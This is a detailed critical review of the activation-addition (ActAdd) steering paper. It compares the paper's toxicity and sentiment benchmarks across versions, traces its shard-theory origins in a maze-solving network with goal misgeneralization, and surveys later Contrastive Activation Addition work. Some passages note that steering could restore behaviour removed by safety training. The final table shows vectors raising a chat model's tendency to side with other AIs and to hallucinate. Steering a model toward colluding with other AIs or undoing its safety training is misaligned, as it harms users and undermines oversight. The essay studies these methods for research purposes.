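Reviews for ICLR 2025 were due on 4 November 2024, and most came in two or three days earlier, according to ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* (2025). The group had posted v5 on 10 October, so v5's claims almost certainly predate the reviews. The ICLR revision came after v5, and its limitations section explains why an earlier claim no longer holds. That explanation may be a response to reviewers' criticism, but it could also have other causes, since forum readers had asked for direct comparisons in 2023 and the group already knew that v5's copied figures came from different conditions.

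The outcome is just as uncertain. The "preprint" label on Leech's website would fit a rejection or a withdrawal, but he may not have updated it.

### One model for every method

The most important change in the revision is that all the methods steer the same model, a LLaMA with 8 billion parameters. Meta released LLaMA-3 in 2024, after the FUDGE and PREADD papers had come out, so the figures for those two methods must come from new runs. These are the main differences between the two sets of benchmarks:

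| | v5 | ICLR revision |
|---|---|---|
| Steered model | OPT and LLaMA-3 for ActAdd; OPT or GPT-2 for the rivals | LLaMA-3-8B or LLaMA-3.1-8B for all |
| Toxicity data | 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts | 2,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts; the /pol/ dataset |
| Rivals in the toxicity test | Prompting, FUDGE, two forms of PREADD, Air-Decoding | FUDGE, PREADD, LMA, LMA with a classifier, SelfDebias |
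| Rivals in the sentiment test | Prompting, FUDGE, PREADD | Prompting and all five methods from the toxicity test |
| Sentiment classifier | SiEBERT for ActAdd; another for the rivals | Twitter-roBERTa |
| Disfluency scorer | davinci-002 for ActAdd; others for the rivals | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
| Relevance to the opening | Reported | Not in the tables |

The revision is inconsistent about which LLaMA model it steers, which makes the experiment harder to repeat exactly. The inconsistency hardly affects the ranking, because every row comes from the same model.

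Researchers who run rival methods themselves may tune their own more carefully. That isn't much of a worry here because ActAdd does worse in most of the comparisons. If the group ran a rival method badly, the true gap is probably wider than the one in the tables.

The new tables also omit the relevance scores, so readers can't tell whether a method keeps to the subject of the opening or switches to a harmless one. The toxicity table has no row for prompting, the easiest alternative. The other methods in the tables all change the next-token probabilities or the prompt rather than activations, so the tables don't show how ActAdd compares with Inference-Time Intervention, the method most similar to it. They don't include task vectors either, the comparison that readers of the May post had wanted most.

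### The new rivals

Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues published Language Model Arithmetic (LMA) in 2024. In one sentence of their revision, Turner and colleagues say that LMA combines the output characteristics of several models by solving an optimization problem involving Kullback–Leibler divergences, the same measure of distance between distributions that they used in the May post. The optimization doesn't have to involve training, because the simplest problem of this kind has an exact solution that a program can compute directly.

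Suppose that several sources each give a probability distribution $Q_i$ for the next token, and that the user assigns each source a weight $f_i$. The aim is to find the distribution $P$ with the smallest weighted distance from all of them:

$$\min_P \sum_i f_i\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_i).$$

If the weights have a positive sum $F$, the answer is a weighted geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

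$$P(x)\;\propto\;\prod_i Q_i(x)^{f_i/F}.$$

The geometric mean favours words that are reasonably likely under both sources. In an invented example, one source has a friendly style and the other a formal one. The friendly source gives "lovely" a probability of 0.09 and "splendid" 0.04, and the formal source gives them 0.01 and 0.04. With equal weights, "lovely" gets √(0.09 × 0.01) = 0.03 and "splendid" gets √(0.04 × 0.04) = 0.04, before rescaling. An ordinary average would put "lovely" ahead, at 0.05 to 0.04.

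A source can also have a negative weight, which pushes the text away from it. PREADD turns out to be a special case of the formula. Its two sources are the model without a prefix, with weight 1 − α, and the model with the prefix $r$, with weight α:

$$P(x)^{1-\alpha}\,P(x\mid r)^{\alpha}=P(x)\left(\frac{P(x\mid r)}{P(x)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

For toxicity, α is −1, so the ordinary model has a weight of 2 and the model with the offensive prefix has a weight of −1.

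Turner and colleagues say a drawback of LMA is that it "requires having trained multiple models". The formula requires only multiple distributions, which a single model can supply if it runs with different prompts, as in PREADD. The drawback may therefore be smaller than they suggest, though the version listed separately in the tables as "LMA + Classifier" does need a trained classifier. That version presumably uses the classifier's estimates to adjust the token probabilities, much as FUDGE does.

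SelfDebias is also close to PREADD. SelfDebias compares the model's predictions with and without a description of the unwanted kind of text, and lowers the probability of words that the description makes more likely. It raises the probability of other words only through rescaling.

Because PREADD and LMA both combine distributions in this way, one would expect them to perform similarly, and in the toxicity tests they do.

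### Toxicity on two datasets

The group again steered with "Love" minus "Hate", now before layer 6 with a coefficient of 3, and scored toxicity with the Perspective API. It repeated the test five times to compute significance. The second dataset, /pol/, consists of posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, a web forum notorious for abuse. The percentages in the table are changes from the unsteered model.

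| Method | RealToxicityPrompts | Change | Disfluency | /pol/ | Change | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | .127 | – | 16.0 | .323 | – | 19.3 |
| ActAdd | .101 | −20% | 20.4 | .305 | −6% | 48.0 |
| FUDGE | .103 | −19% | 16.2 | .269 | −17% | 20.5 |
| PREADD | .099 | −22% | 16.7 | .234 | −28% | 19.3 |
| SelfDebias | .123 | −3% | 18.2 | .299 | −7% | 22.8 |
| LMA | .104 | −18% | 15.8 | .232 | −28% | 17.9 |
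| LMA + Classifier | .090 | −29% | 16.1 | .205 | −37% | 18.7 |

ActAdd reduces toxicity reasonably well on RealToxicityPrompts. It is one of four methods with scores between .099 and .104, which are too close to rank. The results of Pei and colleagues implied a standard error of .007 or .008 for the difference between two methods on 1,000 openings, which would be about .005 on 2,000. Only LMA with a classifier is clearly ahead of the four.

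The result is also better than the one in v5, where steering lowered the toxicity of a LLaMA model by only 5 percent. The new sampling rule may be part of the reason. When the model can draw from all tokens instead of only the most likely ones, it has more opportunities to write something offensive, so there is more toxicity for steering to remove. But steering also increased LLaMA's disfluency by 28 percent in the revision, up from 6 percent in v5.

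ActAdd did much worse on /pol/. It reduced toxicity by .018 there, compared with .026 on RealToxicityPrompts, even though the unsteered model's toxicity is two and a half times as high on /pol/. All five rival methods reduced toxicity on /pol/ more than ActAdd did, and LMA with a classifier reduced it by .118. The /pol/ result probably matters more to users, because someone who wants a less toxic model is mainly concerned about situations in which it tends to be abusive.

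The disfluency of 48.0 is two and a half times the unsteered figure. v5's general excuse is that some loss of fluency comes with the task. The results for LMA with a classifier count against this, because it removes over six times as much toxicity on /pol/ and its disfluency is slightly lower than the unsteered model's.

The excuse may still be valid for this vector. A model can become less toxic just by leaving out the abuse, but "Love" minus "Hate" also pushes it towards affection, which is a stranger reply to a 4chan post than a dull remark would be. A contrast pair of abusive and neutral language might have done less damage, but the revision doesn't test one.

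The choice of settings may also have contributed. A coefficient of 3 and layer 6 are the lowest values in the ranges the group usually searched. When the best setting in a search is at the edge of the range, a better one may lie outside it, here an earlier layer or a smaller coefficient. Layer 6 is also less than a fifth of the way through LLaMA's 32 layers, although the revision repeats that the middle layers work best.

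A lower coefficient would probably have made the text more fluent and more toxic. PREADD's α can also be adjusted, so a complete comparison would plot toxicity against disfluency for each method at many strengths. The revision gives only one point per method, but that is enough for some comparisons. On RealToxicityPrompts, PREADD and LMA with a classifier both have lower toxicity and lower disfluency than ActAdd, although PREADD's toxicity is only very slightly lower. On /pol/, all five rivals do better than ActAdd on both measures. At the settings the group chose, someone who cares only about these two measures has no reason to prefer ActAdd.

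### Why the fluency advantage disappeared

In v5's toxicity table, PREADD's better variant had about four times the disfluency of ActAdd. The revision uses the same scoring model for both, and ActAdd's disfluency is higher, at 20.4 against 16.7. It is also higher on /pol/ (48.0 against 19.3) and in the sentiment tests (about 29 against 19).

An improvement in PREADD can't explain a change this large, which confirms that the gap in v5 came mainly from comparing figures on two different scales. PREADD raises disfluency only 4 percent above the unsteered level on RealToxicityPrompts and not at all on /pol/, which fits the small increases that Pei and colleagues had found.

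The new scale has its own peculiarity. If the steered model was LLaMA-3.1-8B, the same model wrote the texts and scored them. If it was LLaMA-3-8B, the scorer is a close relative. Let $p$ be the scoring model's distribution for the next token and $q$ the distribution from which a steered model actually draws it. The average of $-\log p$ over the tokens drawn, which is the logarithm of the disfluency, then has two parts:

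$$\sum_x q(x)\big(-\log p(x)\big)=H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

$H(q)$ is the entropy of $q$, which is larger when the probability is spread over more tokens. The second part measures how far steering moves the model from its usual behaviour. Disfluency therefore rises when a method changes the distribution, unless the method also makes the text more predictable.

An invented example with only two possible tokens, "and" and "love", shows the two effects. The scoring model gives "and" a probability of 0.8 and "love" a probability of 0.2.

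| Writer | "and" | "love" | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.65 |
| Steered towards "love" | 0.30 | 0.70 | 3.30 |
| More cautious than the unsteered model | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.34 |

A model that almost always picks the obvious word gets a lower disfluency score than the original model for that reason alone. This may be why LMA has a lower disfluency than the unsteered model, for example 17.9 against 19.3 on /pol/. The geometric mean can sharpen a distribution in the same way. When the ordinary model has a weight of 2, as in PREADD's formula for toxicity, its probabilities are squared, and likely tokens gain at the expense of unlikely ones. The table therefore doesn't show that LMA improves the model's prose.

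ActAdd's high figures are more worrying, because a modest change in the style of the text shouldn't more than double its disfluency. The difference may come from where the methods intervene. When a method only adjusts the final token probabilities, a word that would be ungrammatical in its position usually stays unlikely. ActAdd changes the residual stream in an early layer, so every later layer receives a kind of input that didn't occur in training. LLaMA's output usually stays fluent anyway, but apparently less so when the prompt is a post from /pol/.

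Readers would need sample texts or human ratings to know how bad a disfluency of 48 is. That score could come from readable but surprising messages of love to strangers, or from incoherent sentences.

### Sentiment with a new classifier

The group kept the sentiment task, which was to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment, and again used 1,000 reviews. The layer and coefficient were the same as for toxicity. The group used Twitter-roBERTa, a classifier trained on tweets, to check whether a continuation had the desired sentiment.

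| Method | Positive to negative | Disfluency | Negative to positive | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | .207 | 17.23 | .200 | 18.49 |
| ActAdd | .395 | 29.18 | .349 | 29.30 |
| Prompted | .265 | 17.94 | .246 | 18.36 |
| FUDGE | .367 | 17.93 | .302 | 19.75 |
| PREADD | .420 | 19.30 | .339 | 19.05 |
| SelfDebias | .275 | 18.46 | .236 | 20.35 |
| LMA | .423 | 16.74 | .378 | 16.69 |
| LMA + Classifier | .471 | 17.01 | .459 | 17.51 |

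ActAdd nearly doubles the success rate in both directions, so the vector does what it should. It is close to PREADD and to LMA without a classifier. With 1,000 reviews, the standard error of the difference between ActAdd and PREADD from negative to positive is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.349\times0.651}{1000}+\frac{0.339\times0.661}{1000}}\approx 0.021,$$

which is twice the difference itself. LMA with a classifier, on the other hand, is 11 points ahead of ActAdd from negative to positive and about 8 points ahead from positive to negative. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for gaps of that size.

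The best method, LMA with a classifier, seems to lead because of the classifier. Adding it raises LMA's success rate by 5 points in one direction and 8 in the other, and accounts for LMA's lead in the toxicity tests. Training a classifier takes labelled examples, which ActAdd was designed to do without. Among methods that need no such training, ActAdd's success rates are competitive, but its text is much less predictable. Its disfluency is 58 to 69 percent higher than that of unsteered text, compared with 3 to 12 percent higher for PREADD.

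These results also help explain the lopsided unsteered rates in v5, which gave ActAdd a head start in steering from negative to positive. The two rates are almost equal in the revision, at .200 and .207, and were also almost equal for Pei and colleagues. The imbalance therefore probably came from v5's measurements, not from how language models continue film reviews.

SiEBERT, the classifier in v5, is a likely cause. It has only two categories, so it labels even neutral sentences positive or negative. If it tended to label doubtful cases positive, many bland continuations of negative reviews would have counted as successes. The widely used version of Twitter-roBERTa has a third category for neutral text. But the sampling rule changed at the same time, so the revision doesn't isolate the classifier's effect.

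ActAdd's best sentiment result shrank along with the head start. In the negative-to-positive test, ActAdd converted a net 43 percent of LLaMA's initial failures in v5 and 19 percent in the revision.

The reversal of directions casts doubt on another idea in v5, where Turner and colleagues speculated that LLaMA-3 was hard to steer towards negative sentiment because Meta had trained it to give agreeable answers. In the new measurements, the LLaMA model moves slightly more easily towards negative sentiment (19 points) than towards positive (15 points). Unless the switch between LLaMA-3 and LLaMA-3.1 matters a great deal, LLaMA-3 may not have been especially hard to steer towards negative sentiment.

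Prompting does better than in v5. The prompt now works in the intended direction both times, though only by about 5 or 6 points, and the prompted text stays about as fluent as ordinary text. ActAdd's gains are roughly three times as large. This is the first real evidence in the papers that steering can change sentiment more than a prompt does on the same model, since the earlier claim rested on copied figures. How far the result generalises depends on the prompt, because a short instruction is a weak baseline for a model that merely continues text. Including a few example reviews in the prompt might have worked better.

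### The withdrawal of the claim

In the abstract of the ICLR revision, the group states that ActAdd "does not achieve SOTA". It repeats this concession in the sentiment results and in the list of contributions, where it describes the control over toxicity and sentiment as "substantial (but not SOTA)". In the conclusion, it calls ActAdd "sometimes effective", with good results on topics and mixed results on toxicity and sentiment. This summary is much more accurate than the one in v5, though "substantial" is too strong for a 6 percent reduction on /pol/.

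In their limitations section, Turner and colleagues write that ActAdd initially seemed to reach the state of the art, but that "stronger methods have since been released". They add that ActAdd substantially increases perplexity and that their standardized tests on /pol/ show it doesn't robustly outperform other methods across datasets.

The point about newer methods is right for sentiment. In the revision, neither PREADD nor FUDGE, both from v5's sentiment table, beats ActAdd at steering from negative to positive. ActAdd loses its record there only to LMA, especially LMA with a classifier. The explanation is less convincing for toxicity. v5 had claimed 8 percent lower toxicity than PREADD on RealToxicityPrompts, but in the revision PREADD scores slightly lower on the same dataset, .099 against .101, and much lower on /pol/. PREADD dates from 2023 and was already in v5's table. The toxicity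 claim therefore failed as soon as the group tested existing methods under equal conditions, and would have failed even without any newer methods.

The wording about /pol/ is also mild. ActAdd comes last of the six methods on both measures for /pol/, and it doesn't have the best figure in any column of either table. Saying that it doesn't *robustly* outperform the other methods suggests that it wins on some datasets.

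The stated reasons don't include the mismatched measurements, which explain most of the difference between the two versions. In the earlier version, the reductions in toxicity relative to unsteered OPT in the same study were 20 percent for PREADD-D and 16 percent each for ActAdd and FUDGE. In the revision, the reductions for LLaMA were 22 percent for PREADD-D, 20 percent for ActAdd and 19 percent for FUDGE. The results are similar even though the model, the sampling rule and probably the version of the Perspective API had changed, which suggests that the relative effects of these methods on RealToxicityPrompts are fairly stable.

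The withdrawal was also incomplete. In the discussion of AI alignment, Turner and colleagues still write that their experiments suggest one can redirect a model's behaviour "without damaging general performance". That is hard to reconcile with their statement about perplexity a few paragraphs earlier. The factual-recall test gives the claim some support, but that test used a weak wedding vector on GPT-2-XL. They don't report factual recall in LLaMA with the stronger vector from the toxicity test, so the paper doesn't show whether the setting that reduces toxicity also preserves knowledge.

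ActAdd's remaining advantage is that it needs less computation. PREADD runs the model twice for every new token, which roughly doubles the computation, and LMA needs a run for each distribution it combines, whereas ActAdd needs only the ordinary run. In v5, Turner and colleagues measured how much the addition slows down models with 124 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and found that the percentage slowdown falls as models get larger. For someone who runs a large model for many users, a 20 percent reduction in toxicity with almost no extra computation could be worthwhile if the loss of fluency is tolerable. The revision doesn't compare computation and quality together, so readers have to weigh them themselves.

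The latest known arXiv version of the paper by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, v5, still claims state-of-the-art results in its abstract and conclusion. Other sites have copied the claim, including that of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers that lists three of the authors as alumni and reprints the old abstract. Someone who looks the paper up on arXiv or through MATS will therefore find a claim that the authors have since dropped, and will have to read the ICLR text to learn this.

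## From shard theory to eliciting capabilities

The group's reasons for steering a model changed along with its benchmark claims. The group came to the method through shard theory, a hypothesis about how trained agents acquire goals. By v5, it introduced activation addition as a way to elicit abilities that prompting doesn't, although the speculation about goals remained later in the text.

### Several goals instead of one

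Turner and Quintin Pope set out shard theory in forum posts in 2022. It concerns agents that learn by reinforcement, in which rewards make some behaviour more likely. Pope and Turner think that a reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, mainly for use in similar situations, rather than giving the agent a single fixed goal such as the reward itself. For example, a small child who reaches for juice and enjoys it becomes more likely to reach for juice when she next sees some. The resulting piece of decision-making is a shard. A mature agent has many shards, and the situation determines which of them are active.

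A trained network has the same weights in every situation, so if it pursues different goals in different situations, the difference must lie in its activations. Editing the activations might therefore switch a goal on or off without retraining the network. The appendix of v5 still contains a version of this argument, but doesn't use the word "shard".

### The maze network

The group first tried the idea on a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which process the maze as an image. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right, so the rewards could have reinforced both going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. Researchers call the second outcome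 goal misgeneralization, because the agent competently pursues a goal nobody intended.

The group presented this work to forum readers as research on shard theory, and asked them to predict the results before it published the maze post in March 2023. In October, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller account. It tested whether features of a maze predict which way the network goes, using about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4 percent of the time. A logistic regression on three measures of distance was right 82.4 percent of the time on mazes it had not seen, with over a third fewer errors.

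A toy model shows how this relates to shards. Let $w_c$ be the strength of the pull towards the cheese and $w_k$ the pull towards the corner. The probability of choosing the cheese is then

$$P(\text{cheese})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_c-w_k)}}.$$

Suppose the corner always has a pull of 1. The agent chooses the cheese 88 percent of the time when it is nearby and has a pull of 3, and 38 percent of the time when it is distant and has a pull of 0.5. If an edit reduces the cheese's pull to zero, the agent chooses it only 27 percent of the time. The regression estimates the difference $w_c-w_k$ from the distances in each maze.

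Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several context-dependent goals. The prediction alone doesn't establish this, because an agent with one fixed objective could behave in the same way. It might value both the cheese and the corner, discount each by its distance, and go to whichever is then worth more. Shard theory fits better with another result, that the straight-line distance to the cheese predicts the choice even after controlling for the number of steps needed to get there. A good planner with a fixed objective would consider the steps and ignore the straight-line distance. But a poor planner might use the straight-line distance to roughly estimate the steps, so this evidence isn't decisive either.

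### Retargeting the agent

Mini and colleagues next examined the network's activations. About halfway through the network, these form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze, for 32,768 numbers in all. The team inspected the channels by eye and found 11 whose high values follow the cheese when it moves.

To check whether these channels matter, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The network's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to affect behaviour mostly by indicating where the cheese is, though the 11 percent shows that they also carry something else.

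The researchers then set a single activation in one of these channels to +5.5. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this works, they used the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to the chosen square. If the path has $n$ steps and the agent takes the right one at step $t$ with probability $p_t$, the score is the geometric mean

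$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n}p_t\right)^{1/n}.$$

For example, if the three steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the agent walks the whole path with probability 0.288, and the score is the cube root of that, 0.66. Taking the root makes the scores for near and distant squares comparable.

In 13 × 13 mazes, the score averaged over all squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11, using a smaller value of +1.0 in each. These scores are not success rates. On a ten-step path, the agent would walk straight to the target only about 1.3 percent of the time with a score of 0.647 and about 2.6 percent with a score of 0.695, though it could also arrive after a detour.

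Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from the mazes for these measurements to reduce variance, which also made it easier for the edits to steer the agent. The agent was still harder to steer to squares far from its usual route to the top-right corner, as one would expect if the corner still attracted it. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so they infer that the network has mechanisms for finding cheese besides the 11 channels.

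They also steered the network by combining forward passes, the approach that led to ActAdd. In the March post, the group had run the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, then subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector from the network's activations while the agent moved made it largely ignore the cheese. The "Love" minus "Hate" vector is computed the same way, from two prompts instead of two mazes.

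The abstract and introduction of the October paper don't mention shards, but shard theory's ideas are easy to recognise in them. Mini and colleagues write that visual closeness to the cheese "perceptually" activates the network's pursuit of it. They also describe steering as interacting with the network's "internal motivational API", as if the network had an interface for controlling its motives.

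### The first name

The group at first called its technique "algebraic value editing" because it added and subtracted activations in the hope of editing a model's values. In the spring of 2023, Turner conjectured that people could change many safety-relevant properties of a model this way, for instance by adding a vector for niceness.

Thomas Kwa, who had praised the May post highly, objected to the name in the comments. He found it pretentious to claim to edit a model's values when "we don't even know what values are". Turner replied that he had phased the name out "for exactly that reason". It remained only in the group's code repository, which he expected to rename, and in some prediction markets about the research.

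The change from "value editing" to "activation addition" is the only one Turner explained in his own words, and his reason is a good one. "Activation addition" names an operation that anyone can check, whereas "value editing" names an interpretation of its effect. The group kept that interpretation after dropping the name. In the same thread, a reply from the group called its members "Team shard", and Turner wrote that if activation additions could switch a model's priorities on and off, they would also reach internal properties that finetuning can't.

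### The mixture of goals, from v1 to v5

Both ideas went into v1 of the paper, where the group speculated that steering changes the model's currently active mixture of goals, and hypothesized that steering may allow control that finetuning can't achieve. The group also credited the maze work as the origin of the method. Ten months later, v4 kept the speculation about goals but dropped the credit to the maze work.

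The speculation is still in v5, under the heading "Value alignment of LLMs", where Turner and colleagues write that ActAdd may change the model's "currently active mixture of goals and priorities". Apart from that heading, "value" in v5 nearly always means a number. "Goal" sometimes means the model's own goals and sometimes the purpose of an experiment, and "shard" doesn't appear. Turner and colleagues now cite the maze paper to support the expectation that steering works best in the middle layers, but they don't indicate that the method began with an agent looking for cheese.

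In v5, the hypothesis about finetuning has moved to an appendix, which gives the fullest statement of the old motivation. Turner and colleagues suggest that weights hold skills and "mixtures of possible goals", while the goal active at a given moment depends more on short-lived activations. Steering would therefore act more directly on the current goal than finetuning, which would change only the stored mixtures from which that goal comes.

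A weakness of this intuition is that the weights also determine which activations arise in which situation, so changing the weights can change which goals become active and when. If steering does reach something that finetuning doesn't, the reason probably has to do with which weight changes training tends to produce. The group's wording allows for this explanation, because it refers to properties inaccessible to the finetuning "process". But no experiment in v5 compares ActAdd with a finetuned model, so the hypothesis remains untested.

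The same appendix has two other, more modest arguments for steering that don't depend on goals. The first uses the philosopher Aaron Sloman's distinction between "ballistic" control, which sets a course once, and "online" control, which can correct it along the way. Finetuning is ballistic, while a user can add, combine or remove steering vectors as the model runs. The second is about interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. A single finetuning step can alter every weight and so invalidate what researchers had worked out about the network, whereas steering leaves the weights unchanged. Both advantages follow from how steering works, so they would hold even if shard theory were false.

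### Elicitation overhang

The introduction to v5 instead makes a case based on elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has. Turner and colleagues point out that models score much higher on many tests when a prompt tells them to think step by step or includes correct answers to other questions. These prompts don't change the model or give it the solution, so it must already have had the ability. The researchers hypothesize that models have other abilities that nobody knows how to bring out, and call this an "elicitation overhang".

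The group imagines a model that has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians to explain why steering might succeed where prompts fail. The model may contain everything it needs to write eloquent mathematics. But its training texts included none, so a model that accurately reflects them will assign such writing a very low probability, and perhaps no prompt will produce it. Steering might activate the mechanisms for eloquence and for mathematics at the same time.

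The example is attractive, but there's a gap in the argument. A prompt doesn't have to make eloquent mathematics likely in general, only likely after that prompt:

$$P(\text{text}\mid\text{prompt})=\frac{P(\text{prompt},\,\text{text})}{P(\text{prompt})}.$$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of $10^{-12}$ to a prompt announcing a proof by a great poet, and $2\times10^{-13}$ to that prompt followed by eloquent mathematics. Although both probabilities are tiny, the model writes eloquent mathematics 20 percent of the time when given the prompt. If the training texts contained nothing like the prompt, the model's accuracy on those texts doesn't determine how it continues. That depends on how the model generalises, as does the result of adding two vectors that never occurred together in training. Steering may still be better at such combinations, but an experiment would have to show it.

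In the introduction, the group "hypothesizes" an overhang and "suspects" that steering can elicit a wider range of abilities than prompting. It is less cautious in the abstract, where it states as fact that prompting and finetuning don't fully elicit a model's capabilities, and in the conclusion, where it writes that existing methods "fail" to do so.

The elicitation argument also implies a risk, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's broader impacts statement. Safety training may only make an unwanted behaviour improbable without removing it, in which case steering could bring it back. The anger and conspiracy samples show how easily someone might misuse the method. Turner and colleagues hope that the benefits will outweigh this risk. For example, they suggest that steering could counter prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads,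 but they don't test this defence.

The group doesn't explain why it chose the new opening. One plausible reason is that v4 had added comparisons with prompting, so the group needed to explain why someone would want an alternative to prompts. Another is that reviewers at a machine-learning conference are unlikely to know shard theory, but will know that a prompt's wording can greatly affect a model's score. The change may also be due to the paper's new main writer, Leech. None of this shows that Turner or anyone else in the group had lost faith in shard theory, and the group's decision to keep the passages about goals suggests that they hadn't.

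The two motivations are compatible. A model that imitates many kinds of author might contain something like a goal for each, and eliciting an ability might then mean activating the right goal. But the motivations lead to different predictions. If steering changes goals, the model should pursue a different end, and if it elicits hidden abilities, the model should succeed at tasks it previously failed.

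### What the language-model experiments test

The experiments bear most directly on a third theoretical claim in v5, which involves neither goals nor hidden abilities. Turner and colleagues suppose that networks represent features of a text, such as its emotional tone, as directions in activation space, and that each feature's direction stays roughly the same across many inputs. If so, one vector should work on many different prompts. "Love" minus "Hate" does shift the tone of continuations of both film reviews and openings from the web. This supports the hypothesis, and because the group changed the activations instead of only observing them, it also shows that the direction can cause the shift in tone.

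It is less clear how much the result reveals about how the model normally works. A strong steering vector overwhelms most of the residual stream at the positions it alters, a much larger change than a kind word would normally cause. The group limits its own causal conclusion to the contexts it examined.

The claim about goals has much less support. In the maze study, the researchers identified two destinations from the agent's behaviour, found activations that track one of them, and then edited those activations. In the language-model paper, the group edited activations without first establishing that GPT-2-XL has goals, so it could not check whether one had become active.

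The maze also lets researchers distinguish a goal from a habit. An agent that keeps heading for the same place from different starting points, turning left or right as the walls require, is doing more than repeating one move. The tests on language models mostly count words, estimate probabilities or classify tone. A higher score on these tests could mean that the model has acquired a goal of being loving, but it could equally mean that affectionate words have become more likely.

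One of the samples in v5 favours the simpler reading. The vector came from "I NEVER talk about people getting hurt" minus "I talk about people getting hurt", and the prompt described a rock flying towards a child. GPT-2-XL wrote that the rock "was never talked about", then mentioned the pain the narrator had caused and people who were "still hurting". A model whose goal was to avoid the subject would probably not have written this. The vector seems to have carried over some of the first prompt's wording but little of its purpose. One selected sample can't refute the hypothesis, though, and a small model may be too weak to pursue any goal consistently.

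A better test would separate the tone of the text from what it achieves. A steered model could play a text adventure in which the kind thing to do is sometimes to shout a warning or refuse a request. If the vector had changed the model's goals, the model should use harsh words when they help someone, whereas if it had changed only the tone, the model should stay affectionate even when that lets an accident happen. v5 describes no such experiment.

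The experiments also don't show that steering brings out abilities that prompts can't. The introduction to v5 starts with prompts that improve reasoning, but the group says in its limitations that it hasn't examined how ActAdd affects reasoning. In the factual-recall test, the wedding vector did little harm but didn't improve recall. Each experiment listed in v5 uses one contrast pair at a time, so none tests the example of eloquent mathematics, which would take at least two.

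The benchmarks measure control over a tendency the model already has. An unsteered model sometimes writes positive continuations of negative reviews, and steering makes it do so more often. To show that steering had released a hidden ability, the group would need a task at which the model fails with the best prompts anyone can find but succeeds with a steering vector. Version 5 cites better results than prompting as evidence for elicitation, but those results wouldn't show a hidden ability even if the figures behind them were comparable.

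The closest thing to an elicitation test came from the reader of the May post who steered the smaller GPT-2 to write in French. The unsteered model wrote equally poor French when given a French prompt, so the prompt and the vector seem to have elicited the same limited skill. Turner tried the vectors on GPT-2-XL and thought a proper demonstration would need a larger model.

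## Later steering papers and independent tests

In v5, Turner and colleagues claim that steering works on many different prompts, does little damage and may achieve things that prompts can't. Other researchers have since tested each of these claims, but mostly on later methods derived from ActAdd. These methods usually average over many contrast pairs and add the vector at more positions, so they may lack some of ActAdd's weaknesses and have others.

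### Averaging over many contrast pairs

Most of these studies use Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced seven months after the GPT-2-XL post. Turner is the paper's last author. The version in the ACL 2024 proceedings, from a large conference on language processing, gives the first author's surname as Rimsky, so later papers cite the same work as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024).

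Each contrast pair in CAA consists of one multiple-choice question with two different answers. For example, a question asks the model whether it agrees to a change that would make it use more slang. The positive prompt ends with the letter of the answer that accepts the change, and the negative prompt with the other letter. The researchers record the residual stream at the answer letter and average the differences over all $n$ pairs:

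$$v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_i^+-h_i^-\big).$$

CAA used between 290 and 1,000 pairs for each behaviour. It adds a multiple of the steering vector $v$ at every position after the user's prompt, whereas ActAdd changes only the first few positions of the prompt and relies on attention to carry the effect forward.

A simple model shows what averaging should achieve. Suppose that each pair's difference has a part that all pairs share and a random part that is $r$ times as long and points in an unrelated direction. The cosine between the averaged vector and the shared part is then roughly

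$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2/n}}.$$

If $r$ is 2, the cosine is 0.45 for one pair, 0.85 for ten and 0.98 for a hundred. But averaging can't remove anything all the pairs have in common. If every positive answer were also the longer one, the vector would push towards long answers too.

Two studies found the levelling-off that the formula predicts. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, report that CAA vectors made from 5 to 30 examples vary widely, whereas those made from 200 to 500 are nearly identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. In *VSPO* (2026), vector quality rises quickly over the first 100 to 150 pairs and then hardly at all. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that vectors from small datasets work best at low coefficients, while those from larger datasets still work at higher ones.

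All this suggests that a vector from a single pair is noisy. The noise may matter less for "Love" minus "Hate" than for one question about slang, because "Love" and "Hate" differ in little besides the intended contrast. Panickssery and colleagues criticise ActAdd for not working consistently across behaviours and prompts, but they ran no ActAdd baseline, so their paper doesn't show how much averaging helped or whether the new positions helped more.

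### CAA against system prompts and finetuning

Panickssery and colleagues tested CAA on Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained to follow instructions, unlike the models in the ActAdd papers. They also compared CAA with a system prompt, an instruction the model receives before the conversation. For each behaviour, the table gives the average probability, over 50 new questions, that the 13-billion-parameter model assigned to the answer showing that behaviour.

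| Behaviour | Neither | System prompt | Vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AIs | .22 | .34 | .39 | .54 |
| Accepting correction | .57 | .79 | .83 | .93 |
| Hallucination | .54 | .52 | .78 | .87 |
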